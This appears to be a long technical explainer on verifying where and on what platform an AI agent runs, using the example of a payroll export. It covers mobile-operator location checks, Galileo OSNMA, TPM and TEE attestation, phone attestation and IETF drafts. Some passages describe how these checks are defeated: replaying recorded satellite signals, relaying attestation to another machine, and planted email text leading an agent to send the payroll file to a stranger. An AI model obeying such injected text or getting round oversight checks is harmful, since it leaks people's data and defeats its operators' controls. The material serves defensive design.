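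A better database doesn't help when traffic comes through a residential proxy, which routes a customer's traffic through somebody's home connection. In *Resident Evil* (2019), Mi and colleagues bought access to several of these services and sent traffic through them to their own servers. They recorded about 6 million home IP addresses in more than 230 countries and territories. Many of the devices appeared to be compromised, so their owners probably didn't know strangers were using them.

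Delay measurements can reveal that a database has the wrong location for a VPN exit, but they don't help detect a residential proxy in Lyon. The database correctly places that device in a home in Lyon, and measuring its distance more precisely only confirms this. Lists of known proxy addresses help somewhat, but a listed address also belongs to a household, whose members may include a payroll clerk working from home.

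### Confirmation by a mobile operator

A mobile network must track roughly where a phone is to deliver calls and data to it. CAMARA, a Linux Foundation project, defines common interfaces that let other companies use the networks' information. Its *Location Verification* describes an interface that checks whether a device is in an expected area without relying only on the device's own report or the apparent location of its IP address.

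The service that wants to check sends the centre and radius of a circle, together with something that identifies the device. The operator compares that circle with the area in which its network places the device. Version 1.0.0 of the interface, as set out in Orange's *Device Location Verification 1.0.0*, has four answers:

| Answer | Meaning |
|---|---|
| TRUE | The network's area lies entirely inside the requested circle |
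| FALSE | The two areas don't overlap |
| PARTIAL | They overlap in part, or the network's area is larger and contains the whole circle |
| UNKNOWN | The network can't locate the device |

A PARTIAL answer comes with a match rate. Orange's *Device Location Verification*, a guide for developers, gives the formula, where $R$ is the requested area and $N$ is the area in which the network places the device:

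$$\text{match rate} = \frac{\text{area of } (R \cap N)}{\text{area of } N} \times 100.$$

This rate is a ratio of areas. The specification calls it an estimate of how likely a match is, but it equals that probability only if the phone is equally likely to be anywhere in $N$. Suppose the payroll service asks whether the clerk's phone is within 2 km of the Lyon office, and the network can tell only that it is within 10 km. The match rate is 4%, even if she is at her desk. A low rate may just mean that the network's reading is coarse, in which case the remedy is to ask about a larger circle.

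The check only covers a circular area, so the payroll service can't use it to test directly whether the phone is in the EU, as its rule requires. It could instead check whether the phone is within 50 km of the Lyon office, an area entirely in France. A radius of 200 km, the largest that Orange's guide allows, would take in Geneva, which is outside the EU. The smallest allowed radius is 2 km, so the check also couldn't confirm that someone is inside a particular building.

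The reading may also be out of date. A service can set a maximum age in seconds, and zero requires the operator to get a new location for the phone. If the service sets no maximum, Orange's specification allows a reading of any age, so the payroll service might receive TRUE based on where the clerk's phone was before she flew to Toronto. The answer includes the time of the reading, but the service has to check it to notice that the reading is old.

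The code that handles the answer can also introduce errors. Orange's guide describes the response in its introduction as a boolean, meaning yes or no, but its table of fields lists all four values. A developer who read only the introduction might write a program that refuses on FALSE and permits on everything else, including UNKNOWN. Version 3.0.0 removes UNKNOWN and returns an error instead, according to CAMARA's *Releases*, so a program written for an older version needs revision. In every version, the payroll service should treat a failure to locate the phone as a missing measurement, not as a yes or a no.

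Banks already use the interface. *Banco Dayvcoval Case Study* (2025), published by GSMA, the mobile operators' trade association, describes a Brazilian bank that asks applicants for permission to share their location. The bank then uses data from the operators Vivo, Claro and TIM to check whether the phone's location is consistent with the home address on the application. This suits the bank because the applicant is a person who usually carries the phone.

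An agent on a rented server has no phone to locate. The payroll service could check the location of the clerk's phone instead, but the clerk may be nowhere near the machine that receives the file. This check would be useful for a rule that requires the person approving the export to be near the Lyon office. The clerk also has to authorise the check, and in Orange's example the resulting access token lasts 119 seconds. An unattended job at night could complete the check only if she had consented beforehand.

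A phone number doesn't always identify a single device, because some subscribers use one number for several, such as a phone and a watch. Draft minutes of a September 2024 meeting, CAMARA's *2024-09-24 Device Location* (2024), record that this is a particular problem because location belongs to a physical device and not to a number. The participants thought that a location check should probably return TRUE if any of the devices is in the area. Under that interpretation, a check would confirm that a clerk in Toronto was in Lyon if the clerk had left their watch there.

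Coverage is also uneven. Orange's *Device Location Verification* product page has documentation for Spain, but lists France as "coming soon" and lets developers in Romania register for news of a test system. A company with offices in a dozen EU countries would have to find out what each operator supports and keep another check for places where no operator supports verification.

### Authenticated satellite signals

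A laptop or phone can report coordinates from its own satellite receiver, but on a device its owner controls, software can replace those readings. Cryptography alone doesn't solve this. Ootani (2026), in *Context-Binding Gaps in Stateful Zero-Knowledge Proximity Proofs*, analyses proofs that show someone's coordinates lie within a certain radius without revealing the coordinates, and notes that such a proof covers only the coordinates the person stated.

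Some services compare the reported position with other signals. AWS's *VerifyDevicePosition* tests whether a device reported its position from behind a proxy and compares the position with an inferred one. The comparison adds less if the other signals also come from the device, as when it supplies the list of nearby Wi-Fi networks from which the service infers a position, because the same party then controls both positions being compared.

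False readings can also come from outside the device. In spoofing, someone broadcasts false satellite signals that make a receiver calculate the wrong position or time. The European Commission (2025) reported that a growing number of users, including in civil aviation, experience position errors of hundreds of kilometres every day, often without noticing. It named the Baltic Sea, the Black Sea and parts of the Middle East as affected areas. An honest employee near the Baltic could therefore send a position in the wrong country.

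On 24 July 2025, Galileo, the EU's satellite navigation system, introduced Open Service Navigation Message Authentication (OSNMA) as a defence against forged navigation data. OSNMA adds authentication codes to the data that the satellites broadcast, which includes their orbits and clock corrections. A satellite sends each code first and releases the key for checking it later, too late for anyone to use the key to forge the earlier message. A compatible receiver can then confirm that the data came from Galileo and that nobody changed it.

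To calculate its position, a receiver needs both that data and the exact time at which each signal arrives, because it calculates its distance from each satellite from the signal's travel time. OSNMA doesn't authenticate the arrival time. berthub.eu's *GNSS Jamming and Spoofing, aka Galileo's Authentication Algorithm Part 3* explains that a genuine signal recorded in one place and rebroadcast in another still has valid contents. Its timing is false, but the signature doesn't directly protect timing.

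The European GNSS Service Centre's *Galileo Signal Authentication Service underway* describes a further service meant to fill this gap by using an encrypted signal to authenticate the distance measurement itself. Internal testing began in December 2025, and the centre planned to complete the satellite configuration in 2026.

Neither service certifies receivers. The European Union's *Galileo Open Service Navigation Message Authentication (OSNMA) Service Definition Document (SDD)* (2025) warns that OSNMA alone doesn't guarantee an authentic position, because that also depends on how the manufacturer built the receiver. OSNMA helps an unaltered receiver detect false signals from outside, but the payroll service gets a position from a machine whose operator may want the position to be wrong. The satellite's signature doesn't cover the coordinates that the receiver calculates. The payroll service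 would need another signature, from hardware that the operator can't alter, to know that the receiver really calculated the coordinates in the request. Attestation can carry a location signed this way.

Road transport has a fuller arrangement. According to the European GNSS Service Centre's *Celebrating one year of Galileo OSNMA* (2026), all trucks and buses newly registered in the EU since December 2025 must have a smart tachograph (a device that records driving time) with OSNMA. Hauliers can have a motive to falsify these records, as an agent's operator can with a location. But a tachograph is a regulated device in a vehicle that spends its day under open sky. The finance department's agent probably runs indoors on a server with no satellite receiver, so most agents won't be able to use this check for some time.

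### Certificates and gateways for network claims

The payroll rule also requires the request to come over the company network. Checking that the source address falls in the company's range is easy and often good enough. It fails if the company gives up a range and nobody updates the rule. It also fails if the company rents its security gateway from a provider whose other customers share the same exit addresses, because their requests would pass too.

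A client certificate gives stronger evidence. When an encrypted connection opens, the payroll service can require the client to prove that it holds a private key. The client sends a certificate, which links the matching public key to a name, and signs a record of the handshake. That record contains fresh random values, so an old signature won't work. The payroll service checks the signature, confirms that the company's certificate authority issued the certificate, and makes sure the company hasn't revoked it.

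A valid signature proves that whoever is at the other end of the encrypted connection can use the certificate's key, but not which network the connection crossed, because a laptop that holds the key can produce the same signature on any network. A certificate on each laptop is therefore closer to a platform claim, and even that depends on the key staying on the laptop. If the key is in an ordinary file, someone can copy it to another machine.

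The company can make the certificate support a network claim by keeping the key only on its gateway. The agent's machine connects to the gateway, which authenticates it, inspects the traffic and opens its own connection to the payroll service with the company's certificate. The payroll service refuses any request that bypasses the gateway because it lacks the certificate. Microsoft's compliant-network condition serves a similar purpose by routing traffic through Microsoft's own service.

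How much the gateway proves depends on whom it admits. Most companies let staff connect remotely, so the clerk in Toronto can open a VPN to the office and reach the payroll service through the gateway. Her network claim is true, but it doesn't show that she is in Europe. The company can give the payroll service more information by having the gateway sign a statement of where the connection entered, such as "office network, Lyon" or "remote access".

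The payroll service has to trust the people who run the gateway, which is reasonable here because the company wrote the rule and would suffer if the file leaked. The same statement would be much weaker evidence for a service like Amazon, which doesn't know the company. To Amazon, the gateway is part of the operator's own equipment, so its signature adds little to the operator's word.

The company can detect a copied key by comparing the payroll service's log with the gateway's. Every export that the payroll service records under the gateway's certificate should also appear in the gateway's log. If one is missing, either the gateway's log is incomplete or somebody is using the key elsewhere, and both possibilities are worth investigating.

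### Whose location counts

As with Comet, an agent's model often runs on a different machine from the browser it operates. In some arrangements, the agent's process can run on a rented server and control a browser on a third machine.

Suppose the clerk starts the payroll export from Toronto. The agent's process runs in Frankfurt, uses a model in Virginia, and operates a hosted browser in Dublin to download the file from the payroll website. The checks reach these places unequally:

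| Component | Place | What the payroll service can check from outside |
|---|---|---|
| The clerk | Toronto | The area her phone is in, if she consents and her operator supports it |
| The agent's process | Frankfurt | Nothing directly, because it connects to the browser and not to the payroll service |
| The model | Virginia | Nothing, because the payroll service has no connection to it |
| The browser | Dublin | Its source address and its response time |

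The database lookup returns Ireland. A 12 ms response time measured from Frankfurt is consistent with Dublin, about 1,090 km away, but also with London. The location test correctly passes, because the machine that requested the file is in the EU.

The company's rule is meant to keep salary data in the EU. If the agent opens the file to check the totals, it may send names and salaries to the model in Virginia, even though nobody has made a false statement. Measuring the browser's location more accurately wouldn't prevent this.

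Which location counts depends on the purpose of the rule. A rule about where data may go has to cover every machine that receives the data, including the model provider's, but it can ignore the clerk's location if she only starts the job and never sees the file. For a rule meant to detect stolen credentials, the clerk's location may be the most useful fact, because the agent should be following her instructions. A service that may legally offer something only to people in one country also needs the person's location, and an agent in a data centre there doesn't satisfy the condition.

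For the payroll file, the single location test becomes something like this:

```
permit export of payroll_file if
    machine that downloads the file     is  in the EU
    and machine that runs the agent     is  in the EU
    and every model given the contents  runs  in the EU
    and ...
```

The payroll service can test the first condition itself, as far as network addresses and delays allow. To check the other two, it has to rely on someone who can see those machines, such as the cloud provider that hosts the agent or the company that runs the model. An administrator who writes out the conditions separately, instead of just writing "location", will at least notice that the service can't check two of them from outside.

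## Checking platform claims with hardware-backed attestation

The payroll rule also requires a machine that the company's IT department manages. The payroll service can't test this from outside, so it needs attestation. Hardware inside the machine signs the report with a key the operator can't easily extract. On most business laptops and many servers, this hardware is a Trusted Platform Module (TPM), a chip or protected firmware that stores keys and records the software the machine loaded.

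### How a boot sequence becomes a register value

A computer starts in stages. Built-in firmware loads a bootloader, the bootloader loads the kernel (the core of the operating system), and the kernel starts everything else. In measured boot, each stage computes a hash of the next one and sends this hash, called a measurement, to the TPM before handing over control. A hash is a short fingerprint of a file (256 bits with the common SHA-256 function), and changing any part of the file gives an unrelated fingerprint.

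*Towards Quantum-Resistant Trusted Computing* (2026) distinguishes measured boot from secure boot, which stops the machine if a component fails verification. A laptop that uses only measured boot will run an altered kernel, but its TPM will hold a record of that kernel.

The record sits in platform configuration registers. Software can't write a value of its choice into one of these registers. It can only ask the TPM to extend the register with a new measurement $m$:

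$$\text{new value} = H(\text{old value} \,\|\, m)$$

Here $H$ is the hash function and $\|$ means joining two strings end to end. The boot registers start at zero when the machine powers on. If firmware $F$, bootloader $B$ and kernel $K$ all went into one register, its value would develop like this (real machines spread the measurements over several registers):

$$r_1 = H(0 \,\|\, H(F)), \qquad r_2 = H(r_1 \,\|\, H(B)), \qquad r_3 = H(r_2 \,\|\, H(K))$$

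Suppose someone replaces the bootloader. The replacement could send a false measurement of the kernel, but the firmware has already recorded the replacement's own hash, so $r_2$ and every later value will be wrong. To restore the register to the expected value, the bootloader would need to find a measurement that hashes to it, which nobody knows how to do for SHA-256. The boot registers return to zero only on a restart, when measuring begins again.

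This reasoning depends on the first stage being unaltered, because nothing measures it before it runs. An altered first stage could report the expected hash for any firmware, and the final values would look normal. Manufacturers therefore usually keep the first stage in read-only memory.

### The signed quote

To check a machine, the verifier sends it a nonce. The TPM returns a quote, which is a signed statement covering the values of selected registers, with the nonce in a field called the qualifying data. The machine also sends its event log, a readable list of what each stage measured. The verifier then does four things:

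1. It confirms that the signing key belongs to a genuine TPM.
2. It checks the signature and the nonce.
3. It repeats the extend calculation for every entry in the log and confirms that the results match the quoted registers.
4. It compares the log entries with reference values, the known-good measurements for the software it expects.

The log doesn't have to be signed separately, because replaying a false log wouldn't reproduce the signed register values. A register value alone shows only whether there is a mismatch, so a verifier uses the log to identify which component differs.

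Confirming that the TPM is genuine takes an extra exchange. The manufacturer gives each TPM an endorsement key and a certificate for it, but the TPM signs quotes with a separate attestation key. To link the two, the verifier encrypts a secret that the TPM with that endorsement key can recover only if it also holds the attestation key. If the TPM returns the correct secret, the verifier knows that both keys are in the same chip.

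The company's IT department can do this once, when it enrols a laptop, and store the public half of the attestation key with the laptop's entry in the device register. A quote that verifies with the stored key came from the enrolled laptop, which a matching device name doesn't prove. The payroll service still has to link the quote to the request it is checking.

Reference values take the most upkeep, because every firmware or kernel update changes them. If IT updates its laptops on Tuesday night and the verifier's list is a week old, all of them will fail attestation on Wednesday, probably with the same new measurement. A single laptop with a unique measurement is more worrying, though it may just be the only one of its model.

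### The agent's code

Measured boot covers the machine until the operating system has loaded. The finance department's agent starts later, so the boot quote contains no information about it. Linux's optional Integrity Measurement Architecture (IMA) continues the process by hashing files as the system opens or runs them and extending a register with the results. The administrator has to choose what it measures. Many agents are scripts run by a general-purpose interpreter, and a policy that measures only the interpreter would give the same result for any script.

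Long-running machines also complicate attestation. In an early design for tying credentials to a machine's location, Krishnan (2025) proposed measuring the program that manages credentials on the machine. The design did not settle how to record a new measurement when that program restarts without a reboot.

Even a complete set of hashes describes files only as they were when they loaded. If the running program later changes in memory, the registers stay the same. An AI agent can also change its behaviour without a change to its code. For example, planted text in an email may lead it to send the payroll file to a stranger, while its code, model and operating system still match their reference values. *Who Governs the Machine?* (Kurtz and Krawiecka, 2026) points out that a series of individually authorised steps can also add up to an outcome that nobody approved.

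### Attestation from a trusted execution environment

If the company moves the agent to a rented server in Frankfurt, the cloud provider will choose the server's firmware and host operating system and update them on its own schedule. The payroll service's verifier would then need reference values for software that neither the payroll service nor the company controls. The provider's administrators could also read the agent's memory, including the salaries.

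A trusted execution environment (TEE) avoids much of this by drawing a smaller boundary. The processor isolates a region of memory, encrypts it, and keeps out the host operating system and the hypervisor, the software that divides one server among many customers. Some TEEs protect a single program, while others, such as Intel's TDX and AMD's SEV-SNP, protect a whole virtual machine.

When the protected region starts, the processor hashes its initial contents and can then issue a signed report of that hash. Bicakci (2026), in *Making AI-Assisted Grant Evaluation Auditable without Exposing the Model*, lists three checks on such a report: the signature must trace back to the processor's manufacturer, the hash must match a reference the checker trusts, and the nonce must be fresh. Passing these checks is evidence that approved software started in a genuine TEE, but Bicakci stresses that it doesn't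 certify that a model made a good decision.

A TPM quote from the Frankfurt server describes the chain of software that the machine loaded, and any privileged program in that chain could interfere with the agent. A TEE report describes the contents of one protected region, and the verifier doesn't need to approve the provider's host software.

However, the report covers only what was in the region at launch. If the agent then downloads a model or installs a software package, code that the processor has already measured must measure the new item and report the result. An image that accepts any script from outside has the same launch measurement no matter which script it runs, so the finance department could get a valid report for a protected virtual machine that only waits for instructions.

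The TEE also doesn't protect the payroll service from whoever wrote the code inside it. The operator chooses the image, so a genuine report may correctly identify a program that misstates its region. The measurement becomes useful once someone the payroll service trusts has examined the image. In the payroll case, the company's IT department can build the image and give the verifier its hash. If a service received requests from thousands of unknown agents, the people running it wouldn't know what most of the programs do, even if the hashes were valid.

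These checks take time. *Trusted AI Agents in the Cloud* (2025) describes an experimental system, Omega, that runs agents in a confidential virtual machine with a GPU. Over 100 runs, attestation took an average of 8.3 seconds for the platform, 15.6 seconds for the model and 1.6 seconds for the agent, or 25.5 seconds in total if they run one after another. Attesting inputs and outputs added about 0.2 seconds. Caching the reports would remove much of the delay, but the payroll service would then rely on older evidence, as it may in the passport model.

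### Phones

Phones matter to the payroll rule if the company wants a clerk to approve each export in the company's app. Some agents also run inside phone apps. Both major phone platforms support attestation, but their reports differ considerably.

With Apple's App Attest, an app creates a key pair in the Secure Enclave, a separate protected processor on the phone, and Apple issues a certificate for the public key. The company's server checks that the certificate leads back to Apple, includes the server's challenge, and identifies the right app and developer. The app signs later requests with the same key and includes a counter that only goes up. A valid result is good evidence that the key belongs to an instance of the company's app on a genuine Apple device.

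The App Attest checks that Apple documents for developers don't include a record of how the phone booted. If somebody has taken control of the operating system, the app may no longer behave as the developer intended, and App Attest may not reveal the change. Apple offers App Attest as one signal among several for detecting fraud.

In Android key attestation, an app asks Android to create a key and supplies a challenge, and the phone returns a certificate chain that normally leads back to Google. A field in the certificate shows whether the key is in a trusted execution environment, in a separate security chip or only in software. A developer who checks the chain but overlooks that field might accept a software key as a hardware one.

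The certificate also shows whether the phone's bootloader was locked, whether the phone started the manufacturer's system or one signed with the owner's own key, and how recent the security patches are. Many phones can also include their brand and model. The app's name and signing certificate are included too, but Android supplies them to the secure hardware, which can't check them. They are only as trustworthy as the operating system, so the company's server should check the boot state before relying on them.

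Neither mechanism shows who is using the app. If an agent operates the genuine app on a genuine phone, the attestation is still valid. A company that wants a person's approval needs a separate check, such as a fingerprint scan, at the moment of approval.

### Sokolov's experiment

The mechanisms described so far were built for machines and apps, and there is little evidence that they work for the model behind an agent. Sokolov (2026), in *Hardware-rooted attestation for AI-agent evidence*, reports a small test that includes the model. The paper starts with the action evidence package, a signed record of what an agent did, who authorised it and what the outcome was. The agent's own software writes this record, so if an operator quietly substitutes a different model, the record can be complete and correctly signed but still be misleading about what produced the outcome.

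Sokolov's remedy is to tie the record to a TPM quote. The experiment ran on one developer's workstation with swtpm, a program that imitates a TPM. A simulated boot extended registers 0 to 3, and register 3 held a digest standing for the model. Sokolov then made up an action record, hashed its outcome together with a nonce, and put the result in the quote's qualifying data. A simple stand-in for a verifier checked the signature, the qualifying data and the register values. It gave these results:

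| What Sokolov presented | Result |
|---|---|
| The good state with a fresh nonce | Attested: the signature was valid and the registers matched |
| A different model digest in register 3 | Contested: the signature was valid but the registers didn't match |
| The good state's quote again, under a new nonce | Expired: the freshness check failed |
| A forged outcome with the good state's quote | Rejected: the outcome no longer matched the signed data |

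The changed model digest is the most interesting case for a payroll service because the action record still looked properly authorised, and only the comparison of registers revealed a problem. Treating this result like a missing quote would be a mistake, because the machine returned a valid quote that did not match the operator's claim.

The main limitation is that the work used no real hardware. Anyone who controls a software TPM can read its keys and set its registers, so its signature gives no protection against the operator. The stand-in verifier also skipped the manufacturer's endorsement, the check that separates a real TPM from an imitation, so it could not determine whether the workstation had a genuine chip. Sokolov acknowledges this and calls the work a feasibility demonstration.

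Sokolov also used a stand-in for the model, putting a labelled digest in register 3 instead of hashing a model file, so the experiment leaves out a difficult part of the problem. On a working machine, some program has to hash the model before loading it and report the true hash. The verifier can rely on that program only if an earlier stage measured it. The program also has to make sure that it runs the same bytes it hashed, and a model can take up many gigabytes.

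Sokolov also tested each verdict in only one way. "Expired", for example, is meant to cover lapsed certificates too, but Sokolov tried only the replayed quote. The four results are roughly what you would expect from the properties of hashes and signatures. They show that existing tools can express the scheme, which is useful to an engineer building it, but they don't show how often it would give a wrong answer on a fleet of real machines.

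Sokolov also points out that the quote ties an outcome to a machine's state but doesn't prove that the model generated that outcome. An auditor might rerun the model on the same input and compare the results. But most models choose their words partly at random, so the results can differ even if nobody has tampered with anything.

### The Entity Attestation Token and its extensions for agents

A TPM quote, a TEE report and an Android certificate all have different formats, and a single format would be easier for the payroll service to handle. *The Entity Attestation Token (EAT)* (Lundblade, Mandyam et al., 2025) defines a common container for claims about a device, which a service can use to decide how far to trust the device. The token is a variant of two formats that many web services already handle, JSON Web Tokens and their compact binary equivalent. The IETF published the specification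 as RFC 9711, a Proposed Standard, in April 2025.

The standard defines claims for the hardware model, software name, debugging state and nonce, among others. It also allows one token to contain others, so a server's token can include a separate token for a virtual machine running on that server.

The location claim requires a latitude and a longitude, and has optional fields for altitude, accuracy, heading and speed. A token may contain a position that the device calculated hours earlier, for example because it has since lost the satellite signal, so the claim also has optional fields for the time and age of the reading. If both are missing, the payroll service can't assume that the reading is as recent as the token.

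A token can follow the standard format and still contain false claims. A program with a key in an ordinary file can produce a well-formed token with any value for latitude. The payroll service has to check whose key signed the token, what protects that key, and how the signer obtained each value.

RFC 9711 has no claims specific to AI. *Entity Attestation Token (EAT) Profile for Autonomous AI Agents* (Messous, Morand and Liu, 2026) proposes some, including a hash of the model, a hash of the policy on what input it may receive, a list of services the agent may call and a data-retention policy. An agent that uses several models would have a nested entry for each. A layer below the agent, such as the TEE, should report the model's hash, so that the agent isn't reporting on itself.

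The proposed claims vary widely in how far anyone can check them. A machine can hash a model file, but it can't measure where a training dataset came from or whether a provider will delete data after 24 hours. For those claims, a token contains only someone's signed statement. Messous and colleagues contrast their measurable claims with the agent capabilities covered by an earlier proposal, *Capability Attestation Extensions for the Entity Attestation Token (EAT)* (Huang, 2025), although their own list also includes a free-text field for capabilities.

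For models that the operator never holds, like the one in Virginia that the payroll agent calls, they say the token should carry a model identifier, which the verifier matches against a statement from the provider. This is reasonable, but the identifier is weaker evidence than a hash, because the operator's machine can't check which model the provider actually ran. To prove that, the provider would have to attest its own machines.

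Both proposals are individual Internet-Drafts, not standards. Anyone can submit such a draft to the IETF, and the IETF does not endorse it. Huang's draft expired in December 2025. The latest version of the Messous draft appears to be 01, dated 23 February 2026, which expired on 27 August 2026.

Another draft, a July 2026 proposal for OAuth, a widely used system for granting access, uses the same vocabulary for something quite different (IETF, 2026). Its "Agent Attester" is the authority that authenticates each copy of an agent, typically the control plane of the agent platform, which is the software that creates and manages the agents. The control plane's signature may be valuable because it has a record of which agents it started. But the signature need not be backed by a hardware measurement, and if the operator runs the platform, anyone relying on the signature is still trusting the operator.

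### Tying a machine to a geographic boundary

*Verifiable Proof of Environment Attestation Profile* (Krishnan, Smith and colleagues, 2026) proposes combining evidence about a machine's software with evidence of its location. One use it gives is for AI agents that need credentials for sensitive operations. The machine needs a TPM and a source of location, such as a satellite receiver or a signed statement from a mobile operator. The Workload Identity Agent, an ordinary background program on the machine and not an AI agent, collects the location and requests a quote from the TPM.

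The program computes a single hash and puts it in the quote's qualifying data:

$$q = H(\text{key, sensor identity, location, privacy method, nonce, time, program digest})$$

The inputs to $q$ include hashes of the sensor identity and the location. Changing any input changes $q$, and the quote no longer verifies, so nobody can combine Monday's location in Lyon with Tuesday's quote from Toronto. The machine can send its coordinates openly or, if they are sensitive, send a proof that they lie inside an approved area.

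The draft requires six steps to check the quote's format, the value of $q$ and the signature. These steps don't include checking the register values, which the draft lists elsewhere as one of the verifier's duties. A verifier programmed with only the six steps would accept a correctly signed quote from a machine running altered software.

A positive result also covers only the machine and the background program, not the payroll agent. Krishnan and colleagues leave the connection between that program and the software it serves to other specifications. They also leave open who decides which jurisdiction an area on a map belongs to, which the payroll service would need to settle before it could treat a set of coordinates as "in the EU".

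This draft appears to be more actively maintained than the ones on agent tokens. Version 03 is dated 13 June 2026 and expires on 15 December. It replaces *Privacy Preserving Verifiable Geofencing with Residency Proofs for Sovereign Workloads* (2026), which ended at version 04. Slides for the IETF's 125th meeting included a request for its attestation working group to adopt the work, but version 03 is still listed as an individual draft, so the group apparently hasn't adopted it. There is a public reference implementation.

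### Why a signed location can still be false

Suppose the company fits a machine in Toronto with a satellite receiver and a TPM, and somebody nearby rebroadcasts signals recorded in Lyon. The receiver calculates a position in Lyon, the unaltered background program hashes that position, and the TPM signs the hash. Every measurement matches its reference value and the signature is valid, even though the machine is in Toronto.

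Once the TPM signs the reading, any change to the coordinates on their way to the verifier makes the signature check fail. Measured boot adds some protection before signing, because it can show that an approved program handled the reading. Krishnan's 2025 design would also measure the receiver's firmware at each boot. None of this verifies the signal that arrives at the antenna. Krishnan and colleagues acknowledge this and forbid implementers to rely on the TPM alone as evidence of a correct location. They recommend authenticated satellite signals and a second source, such as a mobile operator, that an attacker would have to deceive separately.

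The connection between the receiver and the TPM is weak too. The draft describes the TPM's key as proof that the quote comes from the same physical hardware as the sensor. That claim seems too strong, because the TPM signs a hash that software gives it and never communicates with the receiver. The hash can include the receiver's serial number, but Krishnan and colleagues assume that the company establishes the receiver's integrity some other way, for example through its hardware inventory.

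The reference implementation tries to get the location from a mobile operator and a satellite receiver, and it can fall back on a configuration file. The TPM signs the location's hash in the same way for every source, even though a location in a configuration file is whatever somebody typed there. The payroll service should therefore require the result to name the source of the location.

For the rented server in Frankfurt, the location will typically come from the cloud provider's statement of the region. That is probably better evidence than a satellite fix, because the operator can't interfere with it. But the payroll service then has to trust the provider about the location, since it can rely on the hardware only for claims about the software.

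### What each mechanism can establish

The entries below assume that the signature, nonce and manufacturer's certificate have passed verification. The last two rows apply to code and models on the attested machine, not to a model the agent calls over the internet.

| Platform claim | TPM quote | TEE report | App Attest | Android key attestation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Machine model | The TPM's maker; the machine's model only if its manufacturer supplies a further certificate | The type of processor, but not the server around it | A genuine Apple device | Brand and model, on phones that support it |
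| Boot state | The software loaded from firmware to operating system, if reference values are current | Only what started inside the protected region | Not among the documented checks | Bootloader lock, which system started, and patch level |
| Key protection | The attestation key stays in the TPM, which can certify other keys it holds | A key belongs to the measured code, which must not export it | The key is in the Secure Enclave | Whether the key is in a TEE, a security chip or software |
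| Agent code | Only if the operating system measures the agent's files as they load | Yes, if the agent is in the launch image or measured code checks it later | The app's and developer's identifiers | The app's name and signing certificate, as Android reports them |
| Model version | Only if measured software hashes the model file before loading it | Only if the launch image contains the model or measured code hashes it | No | No |

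## Tying the proof to the agent, the session and the request

Suppose a laptop in the Lyon office, listed in the IT department's inventory, produces a quote with a valid signature, a fresh nonce and matching register values. The payroll service could still send the salary file to an unmanaged laptop in Toronto if it checks the quote and the request separately and never establishes that they came from the same machine.

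### Context diversion and relay

Okutomi (2026) calls this class of failure "context diversion" in *A Verifier-Side Acceptance Profile for Channel-Bound Agent Identity and Authorization*, an individual IETF draft from July 2026. The draft defines it as accepting cryptographically valid material for a different service, customer account, agent, task or target than the accepting party intended. Every component can pass its own check because the error lies in how the service combines them.

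Relay is the simplest form of this attack. *PRA-TLS* (2026), a design for attesting client applications, describes a compromised client that forwards the attestation request to another machine with the expected software. In the payroll case, the Toronto laptop forwards the check to the Lyon laptop, which reports its own state accurately. Checking for a forged signature or an altered log won't expose the relay, because both are genuine.

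A proof can also be diverted without a second machine. If the finance agent and a calendar assistant run on the same managed laptop, a quote from that laptop is equally true for both. A proof the finance agent produced for reading the payroll calendar might also be accepted for an export.

Okutomi's remedy starts by separating expected values from observed ones. The payroll service sets expected values in its own policy, while observed values arrive with the request or come from verified evidence. The service must never treat an observed value as an expected one by default. For example, if it picks its rule based on the customer account named in the request, it lets the requester choose the rule.

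### Freshness and the signing key

Without a nonce, the payroll service could accept a quote that the Lyon laptop made last month, before somebody replaced its kernel. The service has to generate the nonce, because a client could reuse an old one. Okutomi requires each nonce to have at least 128 bits of unpredictability, expire after a limited time and be used only once. If the service runs on several servers, they need a shared record of used nonces, or each server might accept the same quote once. Okutomi says the service should refuse if it can't enforce single use.

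A nonce doesn't prevent relay. The Lyon laptop can answer today's nonce whether it arrives directly or through Toronto.

The proof also needs to be tied to the agent's signing key. The agent's key signs the request and the TPM's attestation key signs the quote, so both signatures can be valid even if the keys are on different machines. In a message to an IETF mailing list, Reddy (2026) warned that validating evidence and a private key independently can allow key substitution or relay. To remedy this, the TPM can certify that it holds the agent's key and won't export it. Including the public key in the quote would be weaker, because any software on the laptop could obtain a public key.

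Mihalcea, Sardar and colleagues (2026) note in *Security Goals and Use Cases for Integrating Remote Attestation* that evidence collected when a certificate authority issues a certificate describes the key's protection only at that time, so they want fresh evidence for the current connection.

A key that can't leave the Lyon laptop can still sign for another machine if the software on that laptop allows it. The payroll service therefore also needs to check that the machine connecting to it is the one that holds the key.

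### The live connection

Most encrypted internet connections use Transport Layer Security (TLS). Both ends of a TLS connection can compute an exporter value from secrets they share. This value is different for every connection, and neither end has to send it. If the Lyon laptop includes the exporter value of its own connection in the quote, the quote won't match the Toronto laptop's connection, and the payroll service can refuse it.

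This works only if trustworthy software on the Lyon laptop calculates the hash. The TPM signs whatever hash it receives, so a program that accepted one from another machine would defeat the binding. The verifier's reference values therefore have to cover the software that calculates the hash.

Weaker bindings have failed in real products. *Intra-handshake (aka Early) Attestation Considered Harmful* (Sardar, Bu and colleagues, 2026) examines systems in which a server proves during the TLS handshake that it runs in a TEE, the reverse of the payroll case, where the server checks the evidence. Some products tied the evidence to a nonce and the server's public key. According to Sardar and colleagues, this didn't connect the evidence to the keys that encrypt the application's data, so a client could accept evidence from a different machine.

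Researchers modelled seven candidate bindings in ProVerif, a tool that analyses protocols for possible attacks, and found them all insecure. The published vulnerability, CVE-2026-33697, has a severity score of 7.5 out of 10. Cocos AI, which makes one of the affected products, published an advisory in March 2026, and Edgeless Systems published one for its own product in July.

Sardar and colleagues conclude that developers should attest after the handshake instead, but this is still disputed. The IETF's August 2026 draft, *Attestation in TLS/DTLS*, keeps attestation inside the handshake and aims to prove that the key signing the handshake is inside the attested TEE. *TEE Anchor* (2026) considers designs robust against relay attacks if they bind session-specific data, such as the server's certificate.

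Much of the disagreement is about whether an attacker can extract keys from the TEE. *TEE Anchor* assumes that this takes a physical attack, while Sardar and colleagues say the failures they found don't require physical access. The vendors' advisories support their account of the published flaw, but not necessarily their broader claim that handshake attestation does more harm than good. The payroll service can avoid the question by requesting evidence after the connection opens, an approach that *TEE Anchor* also expects to prevent relay.

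If the company's security gateway decrypts traffic and opens its own connection to the payroll service, the two connections have unrelated exporter values. *SEAT Proxies* (Ritz, 2026) describes how this breaks the end-to-end binding. So although the gateway helps to confirm the network claim, it makes the platform claim harder to confirm. Okutomi proposes that the gateway sign a statement naming the agent, the target and the route, with its own nonce and expiry. The payroll service then has to trust the gateway about which machine made the request.

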